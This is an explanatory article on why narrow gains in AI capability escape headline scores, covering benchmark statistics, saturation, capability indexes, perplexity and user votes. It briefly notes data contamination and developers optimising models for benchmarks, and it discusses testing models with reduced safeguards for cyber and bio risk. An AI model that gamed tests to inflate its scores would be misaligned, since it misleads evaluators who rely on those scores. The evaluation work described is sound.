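# How professional evaluators detect gains in AI capability that users and headline scores miss

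## What a capability gain is and who tests for it

AI evaluation means giving an AI model work and checking the results to find out what it can do. Most current evaluation concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers cannot determine a new model's abilities from its design, and Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that they do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do. Models also improve unevenly. A new model may be much better at one kind of work, such as finding flaws in software, while its overall score barely changes and most users notice nothing. Companies, governments and independent organisations employ specialists to look for such gains, partly because some carry risk. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as the software's owners.

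### How a test produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Evaluators use it to compare models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks evaluation into three operations: selecting the items, scoring the model's answer to each, and combining the scores into one figure. In the simplest case, the evaluator selects every item, scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and takes the mean. A model that gets 140 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 70%.

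Working evaluators depart from the simple case at every step. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, gives examples in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It selects a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. On an office automation benchmark, a model scores zero on any task in which it breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and that the model had to leave intact. Otherwise, it scores the percentage of the task's objectives that it completed. Another evaluator could drop the guardrail rule and report a higher score from the same runs.

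Combining the scores also involves judgement. The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists these scores for Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, with a total of 26.0. A reader who saw only the total would not know that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

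A headline metric is the single number used to rank a model publicly, and three types were in wide use in late 2026. The current version of the Intelligence Index is a weighted average over nine benchmarks. For user-vote ratings, people pick the better of two models' answers to the same request, and the ratings are calculated from these wins and losses, much as in chess. A capability index statistically estimates one number per model from results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses 41 and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones.

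Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test. The index is meant to measure a broad underlying ability, so a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. General-purpose models can also rank differently overall than they do in a particular kind of work. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167, against 164 for GPT-6 Astra.

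### Capability, score and impression

A capability gain is an increase in what a model can do. It is different from a rise in the model's score or in how good the model seems to its users, though people often treat either one as proof of a capability gain. A narrow gain is confined to one subdomain, meaning a specific kind of work that evaluators can test by itself, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting virology experiments.

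An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a company updates one model three times, and the public ranks it by a general test of 500 items, on which it scored 70% before the updates.

- In March the model becomes able to diagnose faults in the control software of lifts. The test has no item about lifts and hardly any customers maintain them, so the score stays where it was and nobody remarks on a change.
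- In June, 25 items that the model used to get wrong slip into its training data along with their answers. It now gets 375 items right instead of 350 and scores 75%. On fresh questions of the same kind it does no better than before, and customers see no difference.
- In September the replies become quicker and friendlier. Customers say that the model has grown cleverer, but it succeeds and fails at exactly the same tasks as it did in August, and its score does not move.

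Only the March update brought a capability gain, and it is the one that neither the ranking nor the customers picked up.

Evaluators see versions of these problems in practice. The leak in June is an example of data contamination, which Pillay lists among the standing problems of test design, along with deliberate training on a test by someone who has an incentive to do well on it. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, so their scores may overstate what their models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is concerned about cases like the one in March. Its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that models could perform alike on general assessments and still improve in narrow domains that matter for risk. It adds that a model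 may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower on traditional benchmarks.

### Saturation

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Models are approaching the maximum score on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. When it appeared in November 2024, the models then available scored 2%, Pillay reported, and a month later OpenAI's o3 reached 25.2%. Progress on the hardest tier took longer. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on it, but by the middle of the year Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That tier still separated Fable 5 from GPT-5.5, which scored about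 75%, but even a vastly stronger model could score only twelve points higher than Fable 5. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told Pillay that the highest achievable score on a large test is often below 100%, because some of the answers in its key are wrong.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay built around a simplified statistical model, roughly estimates how much information is lost. In its worked example, one benchmark score locates a model on Epoch's index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points, because a wide range of abilities produces nearly the same score at that level. The essay includes a warning against taking the exact curves seriously, and its simplifying assumptions are weakest at the extremes, where scores on a saturated test fall. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, though, because Epoch's own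 fitted curves also flatten near 0% and 100%.

Evaluators respond by writing harder tests. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. Artificial Analysis also switched from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks in an earlier version of its index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that progress in AI was outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

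### Who tests, and for what purpose

Developers' own teams test a model to decide what it needs before release. Several companies have published safety frameworks that name capabilities to test for in advance, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the teams' task is to establish whether a model has any of these capabilities, which then informs decisions about safeguards and further development. Such teams may also keep their own headline metrics. According to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's page of notes on the institute, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

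Governments test to learn about dangers early. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines leading models before and after launch and informs policymakers about emerging capabilities. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour among the subjects the institute examined in its first two years.

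The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit is to carry out unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and to compare American and foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the centre's comparison involving the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine public benchmarks and an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An executive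 order of June 2026 set up a separate process for classified testing of cyber capabilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that aims to inform the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Donations fund it, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Epoch AI, another non-profit, focuses more on the overall pace of progress. Epoch and its benchmarks are not fully independent of AI developers, since Google DeepMind paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's capability index, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

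Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis serve people choosing between models. The company therefore prioritizes testing every model under identical conditions, and reports the cost of running its tests as well as the scores.

### What testers have and users lack

The most obvious advantage is access to models that the public cannot use. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a released model may refuse when a user asks for help with an attack, and the user can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have helped. Artificial Analysis has access closer to an ordinary customer's. It tests models through APIs, the interfaces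 through which developers sell access to programmers, and its advantage comes from how much it tests and what it tests with.

Evaluators can learn more about what a model can do by spending more on tests. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Even a modest test takes more repetition than a user would bother with. Artificial Analysis, for example, puts each model through one set of 100 document-reading tasks five times, for a total of 500 attempts.

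Testers also keep some test items private, which protects against the kind of leak in the invented example. This protection is weaker if a developer has access to some of those items. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the version of FrontierMath's hardest tier described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch holds back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five from the 20 that the company had not seen and three from the 28 that it had. The sample is tiny, but there is no sign in it that access inflated the score.

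Some test questions require specialists to write them and judge the answers. In October 2026 the American centre and the company Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about work that could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A layperson could ask a chatbot the same questions without knowing whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

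Evaluators can also read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look fine even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which evaluators can find only by reading the sequence of steps. Users of such a service often see little more than the booking.

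Most of this access depends on the developers' consent. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that British testing before release was still voluntary in August 2026, although the government would not rule out legislation. Under the American order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers to provide qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. The Associated Press noted that the large companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or not use them at all.

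Testers who get access to a model may also have to keep quiet about it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and that they refer to it by a codename. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the American centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to the Associated Press, the centre had stopped publishing them by November. It still publishes guidance for other testers, including a draft on measuring uplift (the help a model gives a person with a task) that is open for public comment until February 2027.

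## Why an average score can hide a narrow gain

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 of which test whether a model can find flaws in software. An evaluator gives it to an old model and its successor. The old model gets 5 of the 20 software items right, and the new model gets 15. On the other 980 items, the two models have the same total because the new model gains 40 items that the old model got wrong and loses 40 that the old model got right.

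| Part of the test | Items | Old model right | New model right | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything else | 980 | 795 | 795 | 40 | 40 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 800 | 810 | 50 | 40 |

The new model's average score is 81%, up from the old model's 80%, but it gets three times as many right answers on one slice, the subset of items that test a particular skill or subdomain. Anyone who sees only the average would conclude that the new model is slightly better, or no better.

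### Chance and the whole-test score

The items on a test are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, because evaluators want to know how a model would do on the whole pool. Another draw of 1,000 items would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one draw to the next. For items marked right or wrong, it is

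SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. For the old model this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the old model's score is 80% give or take 2.5 points. The new model's 81% lies well inside that range.

A crude way to compare the models is to combine their standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives 1.8 points. The observed difference of one point is only 0.56 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio z and by convention want it to reach 1.96, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

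This comparison wastes information, because both models answered the same items and tend to miss the same ones. A paired comparison checks whether the result changed on each item. Here 910 results stayed the same, so they don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 90 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the gap between gains and losses would typically be about √90, or 9.5. The actual gap is 50 − 40 = 10, so z is 10/√90, about 1.05. Chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly 30% of the time.

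Pairing cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.8 points to 0.95 at no cost, which is why Miller recommends it wherever possible. It does not rescue the one-point rise. Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a test needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V/δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm and a missed difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the squared term is about 7.85. Miller's example, with a V of 1/9 and a difference of three points, requires 969 items, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. In the software example, V is about 0.09 and the difference is one point, so the evaluator would need about 7,000 items.

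### The same comparison on the slice

On the 20 software items, ten results changed and all ten were gains. If the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of all ten going the same way would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This probability is the p-value, and it is far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The calculation is exact because it counts possible outcomes, whereas the standard-error method assumes that errors follow a bell curve. That assumption fails on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed this with a 20-question test of tool use, where some of the usual intervals ran past 0% or 100% and others had zero width. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the assumption.) If a model gets all 20 questions right, for example, the formula gives a standard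 error of zero, as if the model's ability were known perfectly. In simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works well on small samples. For success rates on software flaws, the Wilson interval is 11% to 47% for the old model and 53% to 89% for the new one. They also argue that evaluators should analyse each subtask separately, because questions from different subtasks are not drawn from the same pool.

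Scoring the slice separately avoids dilution, but 20 items are enough to detect only large gains. With the variances that Miller uses for illustration and one answer per item, a gain on a 20-item slice would have to be about 42 points to be detected four times out of five. (The formula is only approximate for so few items.) The invented gain of 50 points is large enough. A rise from 25% to 45% would usually go undetected, although it could matter a great deal to someone defending a network.

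### The cost of searching

The p-value of 0.002 is valid only if the evaluator decided to look at software flaws before seeing the results. Suppose instead that the evaluator divides the test into 50 slices, checks them all and reports the most striking result. This creates a problem of multiple comparisons. If nothing has really changed and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

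The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of slices checked. With 50 slices, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the software result no longer passes. Eleven gains and no losses would have just passed, with a p-value of 0.00098.

The team's plans can change the verdict even when the answers are the same, because the more slices a team checks, the more likely it is to find a striking result by chance. If ten results changed by chance in each of the 50 slices, the probability that all ten went the same way in at least one slice would be about 9%. That is too high for a team to announce a new capability based on one such slice.

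A team can avoid the penalty by naming the slice in advance, for instance from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how that capability could lead to harm. It can also search first, then write new items to test any gains it suspects. A new set on software flaws needs only one test, at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, and six gains with no losses would pass. If the success rate really has risen from a quarter to three quarters, the team can expect the new model to get about ten more of 20 new items right than the old one.

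### Repeated runs and related items

A language model may give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Some of the 40 gains and 40 losses outside the software slice would probably have appeared if the evaluator had run the old model twice. Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more items.

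Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two sources of noise, so averaging repeated answers helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. On the 20 software items, ten answers per item would lower the smallest reliably detectable gain from 42 points to about 24, again assuming Miller's illustrative variances.

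Related items cause a different problem. Tests often ask several questions about one passage or case, and a model that understands it may get them all right. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error tripled. Suppose the 20 software items consist of five questions about each of four programs, and all ten gains concern two of the programs. The evaluator then has something closer to two independent observations than to ten, and two observations can easily agree by chance, as two coin tosses do half the time. An evaluator should find out how many separate cases a small slice contains before trusting it.

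Published error bars may leave out other sources of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The correct figures would be 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

### Weight, offsets, difficulty and scoring

In the invented test, the software slice carries 2% of the weight, so a gain of 50 points there adds one point to the average, and a rise from 0% to 100% would add only two. Weight can also depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that, under the method behind Epoch AI's index, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions.

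Losses elsewhere can cancel a gain completely. If the new model had lost 50 of the other items, both models would have scored exactly 80%. Real models also have strengths and weaknesses that offset each other. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software benchmarks and worse on mathematics than their general index would suggest. The strength in software has lasted through most generations, while the gap in mathematics may be closing.

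Saturation can also hide a gain. If the old model already got 19 of the 20 software items right, the new one could have gained only one. Items far too hard for both models would hide a gain just as well. Evaluators designing a test face a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates with 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty make the test sensitive to small changes, but only in models near that level. A wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions to distinguish any two of them.

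All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress on long tasks. Suppose each software item has ten steps, and the model passes only if it completes all of them. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability q, it passes with probability q¹⁰. Raising q from 50% to 70% lifts the pass rate from 0.1% to 2.8%, so on 20 such tasks the better model would still more likely than not pass none. Raising q another 20 points, to 90%, lifts the pass rate to 35%, or about seven tasks out of 20. The second improvement raises the score far more than the first, even though q rose by the same amount both times.

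Wang similarly criticizes tests that report only pass or fail after the model has done a great deal of work. Recording how far the model got would show the first improvement. But partial credit requires someone to decide what counts as a step, and a model that completes nine steps out of ten may still be of no practical use.

### Indexes with one ability per model

Capability indexes are more sophisticated than averages. They build on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare people who had taken different exams. Its usual formula gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

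P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The slope a, which testers call discrimination, sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. If a is 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model two units below has a 12% chance.

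The formula also implies that the information an item carries about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50% and falls to about a fifth of that maximum at 95%. Hofmann and colleagues used this to choose items suited to each model during the test. On the knowledge test MMLU, their results were more valid and less noisy than those from random selection with fifty times as many items.

Their method favours items with steep slopes, and they found that many items with shallow slopes had wrong answers in the key. This makes the method a sensible filter for measuring general ability, but it could hide narrow gains. If success on a specialised item depends on knowledge that has little to do with general ability, the item will also have a shallow slope, and the filter may remove it along with the faulty ones.

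In the software example, fitting a single θ makes the narrow gain look small. If, for simplicity, every slope is 1 and the 980 other items all have a difficulty b of 0, the old model's ability is about 1.46 and the software items have a difficulty of about 2.56. Fitting one ability to the new model's 810 right answers gives about 1.52, an increase of only 0.07 before rounding. θ would have to increase by 2.2 for the formula to predict 15 right answers on the 20 software items.

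With its new θ, the model should get about 5 of the 20 software items right, but it got 15. It should get about 805 of the other 980 right, but it got 795. The fitting procedure has spread part of the gain over the whole test and left the rest as misfit, the difference between actual and predicted results. The calculation is correct, but the formula describes the model with only one number, and no value of that number fits a large improvement on 20 items and none on the other 980.

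The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. In the original paper, researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Because the inputs are benchmark averages, a gain on 20 items out of 1,000 raises a score by at most two percentage points, so it is mostly hidden before the fitting starts.

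A gain that covers a whole benchmark does show up in that benchmark's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The researchers treated this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

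Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the procedure keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates the models' abilities from the benchmarks in one domain. The general index used almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a large gain in cybersecurity would barely have changed it, and Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to calculate the separate index.

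Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used an earlier version with about fifteen benchmarks. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The domain indexes can detect a jump like this, but they cannot show whether cybersecurity is progressing faster than mathematics over the long run, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

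Another remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). The result was not entirely stable, as four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups slightly differently. Hofmann and colleagues also tried using several abilities and got worse results than with one per benchmark. Even four abilities would not isolate the software slice, because a statistical procedure can identify an ability only if enough results in the data vary with it, and 20 items inside one benchmark are unlikely to be enough.

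### Scales without a natural unit

Another objection applies to all such scales, whether they have one axis or four. They rank models, but people also use them to measure how far apart models are, as when they say that one release was a bigger advance than the last or that progress has sped up. These comparisons are meaningful only if one unit represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Ability has no natural unit that would guarantee this.

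The item response formula itself shows the difficulty. Replace θ with A = e^θ and b with B = e^b, and the formula becomes

P = Aᵃ/(Aᵃ + Bᵃ)

This version predicts exactly the same probability for every model on every item, so no test result can show which scale is right. But three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. The two steps between them were equal on the old scale, but on the new one the second is 2.7 times as large as the first.

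Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. There is a reasonable case for this scale, because one more unit of ability on a logistic scale multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor, e to the power a, whatever the model's starting point. But a is the benchmark's slope, so the factor differs between benchmarks with different slopes. The formula also covers only success on test questions, so it can't be used to work out how that success translates into skill at real work.

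The choice of tests also affects the distances between scores. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so an apparent change in the pace of progress may partly reflect a change in the tests. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. New benchmarks that favour reasoning could account for some of that difference.

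A comparison in the Rosetta Stone paper shows how much the choice of scale matters. It relates the index to time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. By the paper's conversion formula, that increase of about one unit makes the time horizon nearly 50 times as long. A chart of the index would show steady progress over a period in which a chart of time horizons would show a very steep rise, and we can't tell from either chart how much more capable the models became.

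The objection barely affects the comparison on the software slice, because counting items gained and lost requires only that each answer be right or wrong, and the coin-toss calculation needs no unit of ability. It does rule out the claim that the new model is three times as good at finding software flaws because it found three times as many. It also weakens claims that a model is ahead of trend. Converting a score into months helps, since release dates have a proper unit, but a model that beats all its predecessors has to be compared with an extrapolated line, and extrapolating assumes that distances on the score scale are meaningful.

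### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well base models predict text, which does not depend on test questions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should track this measure for their own base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of data. Later phases, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems.

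Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not been trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score 0. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code as the text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.99 is equivalent to giving the right token a 37% chance each time, and 0.91 to giving it a 40% chance.

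Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He favors perplexity because, he argues, large new abilities have followed when it fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 on this measure began to produce groundbreaking results.

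The same data include a long period in which the measure missed most of the models' improvement. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's plot, although they are almost three years apart. Models improved enormously over that period, which included the release of GPT-5, the model that scored about one unit above GPT-4 on the index. Most of the improvement came from post-training, including training in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI concedes that such reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity. Perplexity misses this gain because the test scores the base model's predictions of existing text, without letting the model reason first.

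Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi notes a concern that the plot may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so an improved model could have the same score per token as its predecessor. But the tokenizer change would not explain the larger omission, which is that reasoning leaves the measure unchanged.

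Tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI says nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. It expects smaller falls in perplexity to correspond to larger increases in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score.

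Perplexity is also an average, so it dilutes narrow gains as a test score does. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text concern one subdomain, and log-perplexity on those tokens falls from 1.5 with the old model to 1.0 with the new one. The overall figure falls by 0.01, an eighth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the subdomain is virology and the text is a company's code, the overall figure may not change at all.

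Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A fall in perplexity could therefore prompt evaluators to test more widely, though they would need other evidence to decide what to test.

### The case for a single number

Broad indexes are useful because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so one number can predict a great deal. In the Rosetta Stone paper, a single ability score accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, which was not used to construct the index. Individual benchmarks were weaker predictors, with a median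 of 62% among the 18 that had enough data to compare.

A model's general index is a sensible first guess at its ability in a subdomain that nobody has tested. A lucky run or a faulty answer key also distorts the index less than it distorts the score on a small slice of the test. A team that relied instead on whichever slice looked most impressive would report many gains that weren't real.

These correlations come from models that differ widely, though. In the paper's table of notable models, abilities run from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, while the ten best models at the time lay within about 0.2 of one another. General ability explains most of the difference between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5, but it should explain much less of the difference between models whose general abilities are close, such as two models near the top or a model and its immediate successor. Evaluators looking for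 narrow gains mostly compare models that are close in this way.

Evaluators still need the index because they can only recognize a surprising result by comparing it with the result they expected. A score of 15 out of 20 would be unremarkable if a model's general ability predicted 14. In the software example it predicted 5, and the gap between 5 and 15 is a reason to write new test questions.

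## What ordinary users notice: votes, surveys and a timed trial

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (January 2025) that users mostly don't notice when a model improves, even though more people use leading models in a day than any testing team could hire. Lovely pointed to OpenAI's o3, which beat the previous best scores on several very hard technical tests, often by ten points or more. Many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the weeks after its announcement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people do not fix open-source software or answer doctoral-level science questions, so they had no occasion to see the difference.

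In September 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* that the best models already gave near-perfect answers to a wide range of questions, so those answers could not get much better. He wrote that progress on hard problems in fields like the biosciences was continuing but would take years to change daily life, partly because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow.

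A user could miss a gain that testers can see for at least four reasons:

- The user rarely asks for anything hard enough to separate a good model from a better one.
- The user has an older or weaker model than the one in the headlines.
- The user can't tell whether an expert-level answer is right.
- The user remembers the model's silly mistakes and never sees its most impressive successes.

### How votes become a rating

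User-vote leaderboards record what people prefer when they don't know which model they are judging. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards does the site reveal the names. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings, choosing them so that the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

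P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance of winning, and a gap of 400 gives it odds of ten to one. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty.

Like a capability index, the rating is a single number that dilutes narrow gains. Suppose a new model matches its predecessor on 98% of requests and wins nine votes out of ten on the other 2%. It would win 50.8% of the votes between them and be rated less than six points higher. By Miller's formula, an evaluator would need about 31,000 of these votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

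Chatbot Arena voters could see that newer models were better when they compared them side by side with older ones, but they found the answers unacceptable about as often as before. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes cast on the site between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the last month would have scored about 78% against a typical model from the first. Yet voters marked both answers as bad 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

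Chen and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. They looked at only the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the two models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend.

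People may also have been asking harder questions. The vote log contains no prompts, only labels such as language and difficulty, so any adjustment for this is rough. Adjusting for the prompt labels and the length of the conversation lowered the monthly rise from 1.71 points to 1.57. The rise was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts, and it also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared the same voters over time, identifying them by network address. Rising standards probably account for most of the change. Users might therefore miss a gain for a fifth reason, which is that they expect more as models improve.

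### What voters reward

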